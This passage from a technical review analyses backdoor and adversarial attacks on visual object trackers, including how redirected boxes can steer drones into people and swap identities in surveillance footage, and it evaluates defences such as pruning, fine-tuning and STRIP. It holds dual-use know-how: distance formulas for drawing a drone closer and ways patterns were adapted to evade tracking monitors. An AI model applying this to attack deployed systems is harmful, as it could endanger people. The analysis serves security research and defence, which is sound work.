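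If the trigger disappears before the target has left the region, the tracker can often recover. When Huang and colleagues tested BadTrack on OSTrack, putting the trigger in only the first 1,000 frames after the template did much less damage than putting it in every frame of LaSOT's much longer videos. A trigger in every second frame was also much less effective than one in every frame, presumably because the tracker found its target again in between.

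BadTrack leaves the template clean, which makes recovery easier. TAT's template still contains a trigger after the decoy has gone, so recovery depends on whether the tracker can work with a partly covered picture of its target. Single trigger regularisation, the step that hides the backdoor before the attack, also gives the tracker that ability. With FSBA, removing the trigger from the target doesn't repair the template, and the tracker may stay lost.

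A tracker that searched the whole frame could find a target outside the usual region. But if it started a wider search only when its confidence was low, a decoy with a high score would prevent that search for as long as it stayed in view. Updating the model during the video may explain why DiMP withstood BadTrack, but once the box has moved to a decoy, a tracker that learns from its own recent predictions could start to learn the decoy's appearance. No experiment described here tests wider search or model updating against redirection. The simplest remedy is for an operator to notice the error and mark the target again.

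### Cheng's camera tests

Cheng ran the backdoored SiamFC++ from the benchmark experiments on a laptop with a camera. The tracker at first followed its target, a person, steadily. When a printed trigger came into view, the box moved to it and stayed there while the paper rotated, tilted and changed in apparent size. After the trigger disappeared, the tracker worked normally again.

Cheng printed the trigger for the scene but attached the trigger to the template, the tracker's starting picture, "as in the digital setting", so an attacker would have needed access to that picture. The test is good evidence that a camera can pick up a printed trigger well enough to redirect the box, but it doesn't show that an attacker could carry out the whole attack with printed patterns alone.

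The capture is more impressive because the printed trigger was also at a disadvantage. TAT's generator makes a digital trigger from part of the image it will go into, whereas a printed trigger stays the same when the scene or the light changes.

Cheng attributes the tracker's persistence largely to the cosine window and compared SiamRPN++ with and without it in two similar scenes. When the trigger moved quickly and blurred, the box stayed on it only with the window. This agrees with the calculation above. But a fast trigger also moves away from the centre between frames, and the window lowers scores there. The window should therefore help only while the movement per frame is small compared with the search region.

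Cheng also trained a variant called TAT-EOT, named after "expectation over transformation", a method for making adversarial examples that keep working under real-world conditions. During training, Cheng randomly rotated the poisoned search images, varied their brightness, and added Gaussian blur and noise. In front of the camera, TAT-EOT held SiamRPN++'s box better than ordinary TAT when the trigger rotated, blurred, changed size, was partly hidden or was in dimmer light. Cheng does not list partial hiding or changes of size among the training transformations, so the benefit may extend beyond the conditions in training.

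For these tests, the thesis shows selected frames and refers to the full videos online, but it doesn't report a success rate or how many attempts Cheng made. The examples show that a printed decoy can redirect SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++, but they are too few to support Cheng's conclusion that TAT is highly effective in the physical world. The thesis reports no camera test of STARK, the most easily redirected tracker on some of the benchmarks. It also gives no benchmark scores for TAT-EOT, so it is unclear whether the extra training harms normal tracking.

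### A physical test of target loss

To test FSBA on camera, Li and colleagues stuck a printed trigger on an iPad and on a person, filmed each with a smartphone, and ran a clean and a backdoored SiamFC++ on the videos. The backdoored tracker's boxes were much smaller than the targets, and by the end of the iPad video its box was on the wrong object.

Li and colleagues' physical demonstration is more complete than Cheng's because the trigger entered the template through the camera. The task is also easier, since the attacker only has to mark the target and any wrong box counts as a success. The test therefore demonstrates target loss. Like Cheng, Li and colleagues show example frames without a success rate, and two videos are too few to estimate one.

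### What the camera tests leave out

Neither test measures how the attack changes with distance, and the size of the trigger could be a serious obstacle. In Cheng's benchmark tests, the trigger is a quarter as wide as the search region. Beside a 1.7-metre pedestrian, it would have to be a board about 1.3 metres across. A sheet of A4 paper, 21 centimetres wide, would look as wide as that board if someone held it at about a sixth of the pedestrian's distance from the camera, which is about 5 metres for a pedestrian 30 metres away. The tracker tolerated some change in the trigger's apparent size, but Cheng doesn't report the smallest size that worked.

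FSBA's trigger covers 1% of the search region's area, or a square about half a metre wide on the same pedestrian. BadTrack's would be about 18 centimetres wide. Huang and colleagues found that a BadTrack trigger has to scale with the target, because a fixed 10-pixel pattern is too weak on large targets and larger patterns cover too much of small ones. A pattern stuck to the target scales with it as the target approaches or moves away, but a separate decoy doesn't if its distance from the camera changes differently.

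Cheng's frames include a tilted trigger, but the thesis gives no angles. A flat pattern turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and a camera mounted high on a wall would see most patterns at an angle. The tests also don't show how much of the trigger can be hidden, or for how long. If the decoy passes completely behind a parked van, the tracker may return to its target, provided the target is still in the search region.

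Video compression could affect TAT more than FSBA, because it tends to remove faint detail and TAT's trigger is deliberately faint. FSBA's bold black-and-white square should survive better. It probably did survive some compression in Li and colleagues' test, since smartphones normally compress the video they record. Cheng ran the tracker on a camera's live input and reports no test on video sent over a network.

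Long recordings would show whether a decoy can keep the tracker's box on itself for minutes through changes of light and passing obstacles, and whether ordinary objects set off the backdoor by accident. TAT should be fairly safe from accidental activation because it needs a match between the template and the scene. A tracker that responds to the pattern alone lacks this protection, and over many hours of street video, a similar pattern on a shirt or shop sign could set off its backdoor.

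## What a redirected box does to drones, surveillance cameras and following vehicles

A drone that follows its target uses the tracker's box to steer, so a wrong box changes what the camera films next as well as where the tracker searches. When the tracker runs on recorded video, a wrong box still changes where it searches next, but the footage stays the same.

### How the box becomes movement

Most drones that follow a target by camera steer directly by the tracker's box, according to *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026). The drone turns, moves sideways or changes altitude to keep the box centred in the picture. It flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at the size it had when tracking started, so the box's size replaces a distance measurement.

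An extended version, *FlyTrap* (2025), describes the control program on a drone the researchers built. The tracker sends the program a box and a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the program uses the box's centre and area to calculate a movement along three axes, then adds that movement to the drone's current position. Otherwise, it ignores the box.

This threshold makes redirection more dangerous than target loss for a follower. When a tracker loses its target, its confidence score may be low, and the drone then gets no new command. A redirection backdoor trains the tracker to give the wrong place a high score, so the drone probably still gets a new command.

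For a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, a box 160 pixels right of the picture's centre is about 11 degrees to the right, so the drone turns right. The control rule implies a different movement for each kind of redirection. The table's entries are inferred from that rule, not measured.

| Where the attacker puts the box | What the drone should do |
|---|---|
| On a decoy | Turn towards the decoy and follow it |
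| At a fixed point to the right of the picture's centre | Keep turning right, because turning never brings the box to the centre |
| At the exact centre of the picture | Stop turning, so that a moving target leaves the view |
| At a set distance to the right of the target | Point to the right of the target and hold that angle |
| On the target, but too small | Move closer |
| On the target, but too large | Move away |

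A box that holds still looks like the mildest of these attacks on a recording. On a drone, it could make the aircraft spin.

### The distance example

If a camera's focal length is f pixels, a target of height H at distance d has a height in the picture of

h = f · H / d.

With f = 800, a person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres is 800 × 1.7 / 10 = 136 pixels high. Suppose a backdoor shrinks the box to 0.67 of the person's height in the image, or 91 pixels. The formula then gives a distance of 14.9 metres, and a drone that is supposed to stay at 10 metres flies forward. If the ratio stays at 0.67, the drone settles at 6.7 metres, where the person's image is 203 pixels high and the box is again 136 pixels high, so the control program calculates a distance of 10 metres.

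A follower set to stay at distance d₀ settles at r · d₀, where r is the height of the box divided by the target's true height in the picture. The focal length and the person's height cancel out, so the result is the same for every lens and target. A person sitting down can have much the same effect without any attack.

An inflated box makes the drone back away. If the box is 1.5 times too tall, the person seems to be 6.7 metres away, and the drone retreats until the real distance is 15 metres. The person's image is then only 91 pixels tall, which gives the tracker less detail. The drone may also back into something outside its camera's view.

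The effect is weaker if the error is in the box's area rather than its height. A box with 0.67 of the true area has about 0.82 of the true height, and the drone settles at 8.2 metres. Gu and colleagues measured a size ratio of about 0.73 on SiamFC++ but don't say whether it refers to height or area. A follower at 10 metres would move in to 7.3 metres if the ratio refers to height and to 8.5 metres if it refers to area.

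Those ratios come from recordings, and an attack on a live drone could work better or worse. The box might keep shrinking as the drone approaches, which would bring the drone even closer. But the approach also changes the trigger's apparent size and angle, which could deactivate the backdoor and send the drone back to 10 metres.

A decoy also changes the drone's following distance, even if the attacker only wants to control the box's position. The drone approaches the object in the box until that object looks as large as the original target did. If the box moves from the 1.7-metre person to a board half a metre high, the drone settles 2.9 metres from the board. TAT, Cheng's decoy attack, would therefore draw a drone towards a small decoy.

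### Drones that flew towards an umbrella

FlyTrap tests the link between box size and distance on real products, using an attack on an untampered tracker rather than a backdoor. When the tracked person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the box shrinks onto part of the umbrella, so the drone moves closer.

Xie and colleagues express the final distance as

d = λ · r · d₀,

where λ is the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person and r is the size of the box divided by the size of the umbrella. For an umbrella one metre across and a 1.7-metre person, a box around the whole umbrella already brings the drone from 10 metres to 5.9. A box half as wide brings it to 2.9 metres. The paper defines r as a ratio of areas but uses it as a ratio of lengths in the derivation. With half the umbrella's area, the distance would be 4.2 metres. This inconsistency affects the predictions but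 not the distances measured in the tests.

The researchers began with recorded aerial video and four trackers: three versions of SiamRPN and a transformer tracker called MixFormer. They counted a frame as a success only if the box lay entirely on the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score, so the test measured redirection and not just target loss. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the success rate was 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for an umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person on it. When both the person and the place were new to the attack, the rates were 34.0% and 12.6%.

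They then built a drone but, for safety, carried it by hand instead of flying it. They moved it towards the umbrella until the tracker's box was as large as it had been at the start. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and place as in the videos used to design the patterns.

Every run ended within 9 metres, which the researchers take as the range of a net gun, but four of the seven runs also began within that range if the starting distances were a metre apart. Getting within 0.5 metres is much harder. A drone starting from 6 metres gets that close only if the box shrinks to a twelfth of the person's true height. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the box during the approach brought the drone within 0.5 metres in every run, on both MixFormer and one version of SiamRPN. Patterns without this feature never did, as the formula predicts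 for a box that stays at a constant fraction of the true size.

The last test used three commercial drones in real flight, ten flights each, without knowledge of their tracking software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 of 10 |
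| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 of 10 |

In one flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the remote controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. This is good evidence that the shrinking box caused the approach. Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones, so not just any patterned umbrella will work.

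Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking. The starting distances may explain part of the difference. To bring a drone from 2 metres to 0.5, the box has to be a quarter of the true height, but from 12 metres it has to be a twenty-fourth. Ten flights per drone are also too few to estimate crash rates precisely. A drone that crashed in a quarter of all flights would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash.

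UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, reports that the team told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness. It adds that criminals could use such an attack against police drones, and that people being stalked by drone could use it to protect themselves.

FlyTrap shows that a wrong box can make a commercial drone fly towards a person, sometimes close enough to collide. It doesn't show that poisoned training data could produce such a box on these drones, or that a backdoor would stay active throughout the approach.

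### Checks that look for an implausible box

Xie and colleagues also tested FlyTrap against three existing defences, each of which looks for a different inconsistency:

- PercepGuard checks whether the box's shape and movement over the last ten frames fit a pedestrian.
- VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the box from a separate person detector, and checks whether the person's body moves naturally.
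- VisionGuard looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own movement.

The researchers then adapted the umbrella patterns to get past these checks. The alarm rates, averaged over the four trackers, were as follows.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Plain umbrella | not given | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

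VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting, including settings at which normal tracking set off false alarms. VOGUES was the most sensitive to FlyTrap, but it would be hard to use in the rain because a plain umbrella set it off more often than the adapted attack did.

In one respect, a tracker backdoor should be easier for VOGUES to catch than the umbrella. To evade VOGUES, the umbrella had to fool the person detector and the body-pose estimator as well as the tracker. A backdoor in the tracker doesn't affect a separately trained detector, which should still find the real person.

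But in this test, VOGUES accepted the two boxes as a match if their IoU was at least 0.5. A box centred on the person with 0.71 times the true width and height just meets that limit, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. An attacker could therefore bring a drone from 10 metres away to 7.1 metres without failing the comparison. A stricter limit would catch this but would also cause more false alarms, since ordinary detectors and trackers don't agree perfectly.

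Other defences seem less ready for use on drones. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or certified protection made specifically for single-object trackers. They think an existing method that cleans each frame before tracking is too slow for a live drone.

### Steering a tracker along a chosen path

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence for distance because it comes only from recordings. In *SPARK* (2020), Guo, Xie and colleagues added faint changes to the pixels of each frame to make an untampered tracker follow a path they chose. They motivated the attack with a picture of a drone leaving its target and flying along the attacker's path, but they didn't test it on a flying drone.

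Their paths were irregular, with a random step of 1 to 10 in each frame, presumably in pixels. A frame counted as a success if the centre of the box was within 20 pixels of the chosen point. For a camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, that is an error of up to 1.4 degrees, or 25 centimetres at 10 metres, so a controlled drone would point close to the attacker's chosen point instead of at its target.

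On UAV123, the benchmark filmed from drones, SPARK succeeded in 54.8% of frames against SiamRPN++ with AlexNet, a small, old feature extractor. A simple one-step attack achieved 3.7%, so chance doesn't explain the result. SPARK was less effective against stronger networks. On OTB100, its success rate was 74.6% with AlexNet, 51.4% with MobileNetV2 and 23.8% with ResNet-50. Changes calculated for one of these networks rarely worked on another, with success rates between 6% and 7%.

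The attack also works better with access to the attacked tracker's own predictions, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. When Guo and colleagues withheld them, the rate for AlexNet on OTB100 fell from 74.6% to 46.2%.

UAV123 can't show how a drone would respond to a false box, because its videos don't change when the box moves. A live drone would turn towards the false box, shifting everything else in the picture. The attacker would have to keep adjusting the box's path to allow for the drone's response. A backdoor that fixes the path in advance can't do that, although a person carrying a decoy could.

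No known experiment has tested a redirection backdoor in a complete control loop, and no known report describes one in a product or in the field. FlyTrap tested a complete control loop without a backdoor, while Cheng's camera tests used a backdoored tracker whose box didn't steer anything. The lack of field reports is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because owners have little reason to look for them.

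The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could fly the same drone with clean and with backdoored weights, each with and without the trigger, and measure its distance and heading. They could start safely by carrying the drone by hand, as in FlyTrap.

### Surveillance: the wrong person in view or the wrong name on a path

A motorised camera, like a drone, uses the centre of the box to steer, in this case by panning and tilting. If the box moves to a decoy, the camera turns away from its target. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, the target leaves the view once the camera has panned 39 degrees away from it. After that, there is no footage of the target unless another camera covers the same place.

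A fixed camera keeps filming the whole scene, but if the box moves from one person to another, the tracking record assigns the second person's path to the first. Somebody who replays the video can correct the record. By then, the error may already have led a guard to the wrong person or kept an automatic alarm from going off.

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that most surveillance systems use multi-object trackers, so they consider the practical effect of attacks on single-object trackers unclear. Their attack, AdvTraj, causes identity errors in multi-object trackers through the way a person walks. It involves no backdoor, printed pattern or change to the video.

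The trackers they attacked find people afresh in every frame and then decide who is who. For each known identity, a motion model predicts where that person's box should be, on the assumption that people keep moving steadily. The tracker then pairs predictions with detected boxes so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If a and b are two people's detected boxes, A and B are the predicted boxes for their identities and D is the mismatch between two boxes, the tracker prefers to swap the identities when

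D(a, B) + D(b, A) < D(a, A) + D(b, B).

Suppose the correct pairs have mismatches of 0.7 and 0.3, and the crossed pairs have 0.4 each. The crossed total of 0.8 is lower than the correct total of 1.0, so the tracker swaps the two identities, though both boxes still fit real people. This can happen when someone changes speed close to another person, because the box predicted for the first person then overlaps the second.

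Wang and colleagues tested six trackers in a driving simulator and then with real pedestrians. For the surveillance tests, they simulated a high camera and filmed from a rooftop. The simulated attacker calculated each step to fool a tracker called SORT, then reused the same paths against the other five. The filmed attacker used simple manoeuvres. The table shows the share of trials in which identities moved to the wrong person. The figures in brackets are the rates for people whose paths crossed without an attack.

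| Tracker | Simulated | Filmed, similar clothes | Filmed, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Filmed attacks succeeded less often than simulated ones, even though they only had to transfer one identity, while simulated attacks had to swap both and keep them swapped. Human walkers evidently can't reproduce the calculated paths, and real detectors also make errors when one person blocks another from view.

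StrongSORT's result suggests that a tracker's design matters a great deal. StrongSORT compares people's appearance and has a motion model that adapts better to irregular movement, but it was also the slowest of the six trackers.

Even without an attack, several trackers confused people in 6% to 14% of the filmed crossings. An investigator who finds a path assigned to the wrong person therefore has poor evidence of a backdoor or any other attack.

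### What other sensors would catch in a vehicle

A vehicle that follows another by camera alone would make the same distance error as a drone. Suppose it drives at 10 metres per second and stays 20 metres, or two seconds, behind the leading vehicle. If the box shrinks to 0.67 of the true height, the following vehicle closes to 13.4 metres, or 1.3 seconds.

Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, should catch this easily. In the pedestrian example, the box implies a distance of 14.9 metres, while the lidar measures 10. But a distance sensor is much less useful against a decoy, because the decoy is a real object and its measured distance is correct. The table shows what each check could probably detect, based on how it works, because none of the experiments above tested these checks against a redirection backdoor.

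| Check | Box of the wrong size | Box on a decoy board | Box on another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from radar or lidar | Yes | Only if the distance changes suddenly | Only if the distance changes suddenly |
| Map of roads and buildings | No | Only if the board is somewhere the target couldn't be | Rarely |
| Person detector, run repeatedly | If the error exceeds the tolerance | Yes | No |
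| Comparison with the target's original appearance | Not reliably | Yes | If the two people look different |

A decoy of the same kind as the target, such as a second pedestrian carrying the trigger, is the hardest to detect. Checks against distance, the map and the detector may all confirm that a person is there, but only an identity check can show that it is the wrong person.

Identity checks aren't reliable on their own either. Wang and colleagues suggest defending against AdvTraj with depth from lidar or several cameras, and with better comparison of appearance. But they found that DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, mixed people up in 22.5% to 30% of filmed crossings without an attack, even when their clothes were different. When two people overlap in the picture, each box contains part of the other person, which can corrupt the stored appearance.

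A limit on how fast the box can move could catch some redirections. In TAT's main benchmark test, the trigger was the equivalent of about 0.8 metres away. A box that covers this distance between two frames at 30 frames per second moves at 24 metres per second, faster than any pedestrian. But a gradual drift would pass this check. If a pedestrian's box is 0.85 metres wide and shifts by a tenth of its width per frame, it moves at about 2.6 metres per second, the speed of a gentle run.

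Running a detector on every frame offers more protection, because the system doesn't depend on one earlier box. Wang and colleagues cite research in which an attack on the detector had to succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect a multi-object tracker. The drone Xie and colleagues built has a person detector, but uses it only at the start, to tighten the box the operator draws.

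Vehicles that use multi-object tracking are still at risk. Wang and colleagues also filmed the AdvTraj attack from the bonnet of a car, and identities moved to the wrong pedestrian in up to 45% of trials, compared with 20% for the same tracker without an attack. A driving system that mixes up two pedestrians' past movements may predict that the wrong one will step into the road. The researchers analysed the footage afterwards, so the errors didn't cause any vehicle to brake or swerve.

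The interval between checks also matters. At the 5 metres per second recorded for the DJI Mini 4 Pro, a drone covers 5 metres between checks if its detector runs once a second. Flying at that speed towards a person 2 metres away, it would reach them in 0.4 seconds.

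## Finding and removing a redirection backdoor

Sensor checks on a drone or vehicle can react only after the box has moved. Owners can also look for a redirection backdoor earlier, in the training data or the trained weights. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts defences by the stage at which they act, and treats checks for dirty-label and clean-label poisoning separately.

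Only the victim of a poison-only attack can check the training data, because someone who downloaded finished weights can examine only the network and its behaviour.

### Auditing frames and boxes

Dirty-label poisoning leaves boxes in the wrong place, such as one moved from the example pedestrian to a pattern 100 pixels away. A program could look for these by comparing each box with those in neighbouring frames or with an object detector's output. Both checks are plausible, but no known experiment has tested either on poisoned tracking data.

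Comparing the boxes in neighbouring frames should work well against scattered poisoning. If the attacker alters 10% of frames at random, both neighbours of a false box are correct in 81% of cases. In those cases the box jumps 100 pixels away and back within two frames, which few real objects do. If the attacker poisons whole videos, however, the box can follow the pattern smoothly. The comparison is also impossible for still photographs, and Huang and colleagues trained both SiamRPN++ and OSTrack partly on COCO, a photograph collection.

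A detector can check the box in a single picture. In the pedestrian example, it would detect a person 100 pixels from the box and nothing inside it. But a detector trained on COCO recognizes 80 classes of object, far fewer than the tracking dataset GOT-10k contains, so an object it can't recognize is often the correct target. A person would have to look at the boxes that the detector flags.

False box sizes are harder to spot than false positions. If a box is only 10% too small in width and height, careful annotators might differ from each other by nearly as much.

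Clean-label poisoning leaves every box correct, so the remaining evidence is the trigger pattern itself. An auditor could search for nearly identical patches inside the boxes of unrelated targets, such as a kite, a crab and a surfboard. This search should work best against a fixed, bold pattern and less well against smooth triggers like those in *TSBA*. It might miss a trigger that changes from sample to sample.

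Huang and colleagues suggest mixing or regenerating the backgrounds of training images to destroy BadTrack's triggers. That wouldn't remove a redirection trigger of the kind Gu and colleagues use, because their pattern lies inside the annotated box. Huang and colleagues also advise researchers to get data from official sources and to try to reproduce a model's published results. Reproducing the results is a weak test for backdoors, which are designed to leave tracking on clean video intact. Checking a mirror's files against checksums from the official site would take little effort and would expose either kind of poisoning, if the official copy is clean.

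A victim who runs the training can also monitor the loss for signs of a backdoor. Cheng notes that the loss on backdoor samples falls faster than the ordinary loss, and proposes a network that learns this difference and suppresses the backdoor's contribution to training. The thesis presents this as future work and includes no experiment testing it.

### Pruning the network

Fine-Pruning removes parts of a network that ordinary images hardly use, because backdoors often sit there. Each channel in a layer's output maps where one learned feature appears in the picture. The defender runs clean video through the tracker, ranks the channels by how strongly they respond, and removes the weakest. In a layer with 256 channels, a pruning rate of 50% leaves 128.

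Cheng pruned the last layer of the feature extractor in backdoored trackers and tested them on OTB100. For each pruning rate, the thesis plots the AUC on clean video and the share of frames in which the box lands on the trigger. Pruning defeated basic TAT by sharply reducing its hit rate on the trigger. Cheng calls the drop dramatic but gives no figure.

Damage to clean tracking limits how many channels an owner can prune. In the thesis's curves for modified versions of TAT, the clean AUC drops sharply at a pruning rate of about 70%. If the curve for basic TAT has a similar shape, an owner could remove half of the channels and still have a usable tracker.

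An owner who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean AUC, and has to choose a pruning rate without knowing whether the backdoor is gone. A low hit rate on the trigger also doesn't prove that the tracker has returned to its target. Cheng's curves don't include the overlap with the true target while the trigger is present, so the pruned tracker might follow the pedestrian again, or it might drift somewhere else, in which case pruning would have turned redirection into target loss.

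Cheng also trained a variant of TAT to resist Fine-Pruning and the run-time check STRIP. The variant largely withstood both, and its hit rate on OTB100 was 92.4% instead of 97.8%.

Pruning did much less against BadTrack. Huang and colleagues pruned OSTrack's attention heads, which compute weighted sums between tokens in parallel, starting with the least important. As they pruned more heads, tracking on LaSOT videos with the trigger improved slightly but never came close to normal, while tracking on clean videos got worse. The attack, the network and the ranking rule all differ from Cheng's test, so we can't tell which of them made pruning less effective.

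### Training on clean video

Fine-tuning trains the finished network a little longer on clean data to try to make it forget the backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a SiamRPN++ tracker backdoored with clean-label BadTrack, using 5% of the clean training data, and measured its expected average overlap on VOT2018.

| Tracker | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
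|---|---|---|
| Cleanly trained | 0.359 | 0.334 |
| Backdoored | 0.368 | 0.075 |
| Backdoored, then fine-tuned for 20 epochs | not given as a number | about 0.2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that BadTrack is robust to fine-tuning. This slightly overstates the result, because fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the backdoored tracker's score with the trigger and a cleanly trained tracker's score. The remaining gap is still too large for anyone who depends on the tracker. Fine-tuning on all the clean data also failed to restore the tracker completely, and overfitting made it worse on clean video. Huang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on that much data takes as much effort as training a new tracker, so an owner who has the data would do better to start again.

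BadTrack only makes the tracker lose its target, and Cheng doesn't report results for fine-tuning alone against TAT. Clean video contains no trigger, so fine-tuning on it never directly corrects the tracker's response to one. This gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning would only partly remove redirection backdoors too.

The nearest evidence from newer models is also discouraging. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked SAM2 and similar models, which follow an object that the user marks but return its outline instead of a box. Fine-tuning, pruning, STRIP and a feature test called Spectral Signatures were largely ineffective against their backdoor. The attack assumed control of the training and mainly aimed to make the model lose the target by returning an empty outline. BadNets succeeded less than 5% of the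 time on these models, so they may be harder to backdoor.

### Searching the network for signs of a trigger

Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned samples by their features, the numbers that the network computes from each picture. The defender subtracts the average feature vector m from every sample's vector x, finds the direction v in which the samples vary most, and gives each sample the outlier score

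score = [v · (x − m)]².

A small group of poisoned samples should have high scores if its features are unusual. Cheng tested this on 50 clean and 50 poisoned samples, using only the TAT variant trained with defences in mind. The clean samples scored clearly higher, so a defender who discarded the highest-scoring samples would have removed clean data instead of poisoned data.

The even split makes this a hard test for the method. If the two groups lie a distance D apart along v and each makes up half of the data, the average is halfway between them and both groups score D²/4. If only 10% of the samples are poisoned, the poisoned ones score 0.81D² and the clean ones 0.01D². The method could therefore do better at the poisoning rates that attackers use, if Cheng computed the average over those 100 samples. Basic TAT might also be easier to find than the variant.

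BadTrack leaves a strong trace in the tracker's features. Huang and colleagues plotted the features that a backdoored SiamRPN++ extracted from 100 LaSOT frames, with and without the trigger, and the two sets separated clearly. However, they already knew which frames carried the trigger, and a defender would first have to identify them.

Cheng's other test, DF-TND, needs no poisoned samples. The defender computes a disturbance that works across many images and measures how much it raises each of the network's outputs. In a backdoored classifier, the output for the attacker's chosen class should rise much more than the others. Cheng treated the cells of the tracker's response map as the outputs and found no single peak for the TAT variant.

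That result is unsurprising because TAT's peak follows the trigger instead of staying in one cell. DF-TND might work better against a backdoor that always moves the box to the same place in the crop.

A more direct approach is to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that produces the suspected behaviour, as ODSCAN does for object detectors. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), ODSCAN fails when the attack doesn't turn one particular class of object into another. A general tracker has no object classes, so the search would need a different criterion, such as whether a pattern reliably pulls the box towards itself.

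Clean trackers would fail such a test too, since the universal patterns of Li, Shi and colleagues redirect an untampered SiamFC++. A defender would have to show that the suspect tracker responds to a smaller or fainter pattern than a clean one does, and nobody seems to have measured how small or faint a pattern must be to tell the two apart.

Patterns that capture the tracker's box could still be useful for repair. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) retrains a compromised detector on deliberately disturbed images, with an additional loss that restores the correct class's score for the affected object. Its introduction describes repairing detectors with limited clean data as largely unexplored. A tracker could similarly be trained to stay on its target when these patterns are added to the images. *SecureGaze* (2025) could also serve as a template,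 because it defends networks that estimate where a person is looking, a continuous output like box coordinates. Neither paper concerns trackers, and no defence specifically for tracker backdoors seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

### Blending in an unrelated image

STRIP tests the input while the system is running. For an image classifier, the defender blends an unrelated picture into the input. The predicted class normally changes, but if the input contains a trigger, the network tends to keep predicting the attacker's class.

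Cheng adapted this to tracking by adding a frame from another video to the search region, with both pictures at 70% strength, and measuring the entropy of the response map. If pᵢ is the share of the total response in cell i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy of the tracker's response is 0 bits when one cell has the whole response and about 9.3 bits when the response is spread evenly over a 25 × 25 grid. An unusually low value suggests that something in the picture keeps the response concentrated despite the blending.

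Cheng concludes that STRIP can also detect basic TAT, whose trigger still produced a peak in the blended picture. One sentence in the thesis attributes the low entropy to the TAT variant instead, but this is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the previous sentence. The thesis presents the entropies as histograms and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

False alarms could be a serious problem, because a good tracker should recognise its target against any background. In Cheng's example, even the clean search region still produced a response at the centre after blending. The defender therefore can't treat a lasting peak as proof of a trigger and has to decide how concentrated a response must be to count as suspicious.

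*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that STRIP and three other general methods fail completely at detecting backdoor triggers in the inputs to object detectors. A method called TRACE achieved an average F1 score of 0.88 out of 1 over 42 backdoored models, where F1 accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms. According to *BadDet+* (2026), TRACE uses the fact that a detector's confidence in an object with a trigger hardly varies when the background changes strongly. Steady confidence may be a less useful sign in tracking, where a clearly visible target without a trigger should also get a steady score.

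STRIP also slows the tracker. Cheng's backdoored SiamRPN++ processed about 52 clean frames per second. Running one blended copy of every frame after the original would roughly halve that speed, and running several would make the tracker too slow for a live drone on the same hardware.

### Changing the picture before tracking

Some defences alter every frame to try to disrupt the trigger. Li and colleagues note that in tracking, these changes must not move the objects, so defenders cannot use some of the shifts and flips that they use with classifiers. Defenders can still change the colours or add noise.

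Altering the input video did not help against BadTrack in tests by Huang and colleagues. They ran the backdoored SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 videos with changed hue, brightness, saturation and contrast. Stronger changes in hue and saturation made tracking worse both with and without the trigger, and changes in brightness and contrast didn't restore it. Gaussian noise, which alters each pixel by a small random amount, also made tracking worse in both cases.

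The same treatments can work better against adversarial perturbations. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests them on attacks against multi-object trackers that have no backdoor. It scores the results with HOTA, which combines how well a tracker detects objects with how consistently it identifies them from frame to frame.

| Tracker | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, colour changes | Attack, Gaussian noise |
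|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 53.2 | 53.2 |

Both treatments recovered about two thirds of the lost score on MOTRv2 but only about a tenth on MOTR. A backdoor trigger is probably harder to disrupt than a finely calculated perturbation, because the network has learned to recognise the trigger in many different pictures. Training for Cheng's camera version of TAT also included changes in brightness and noise.

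Li and colleagues also claim that their attack resists potential defences, as does the abstract of *TSBA*. The abstract doesn't name the defences, so it gives a tracker's owner little to act on.

### Checking the box for consistency

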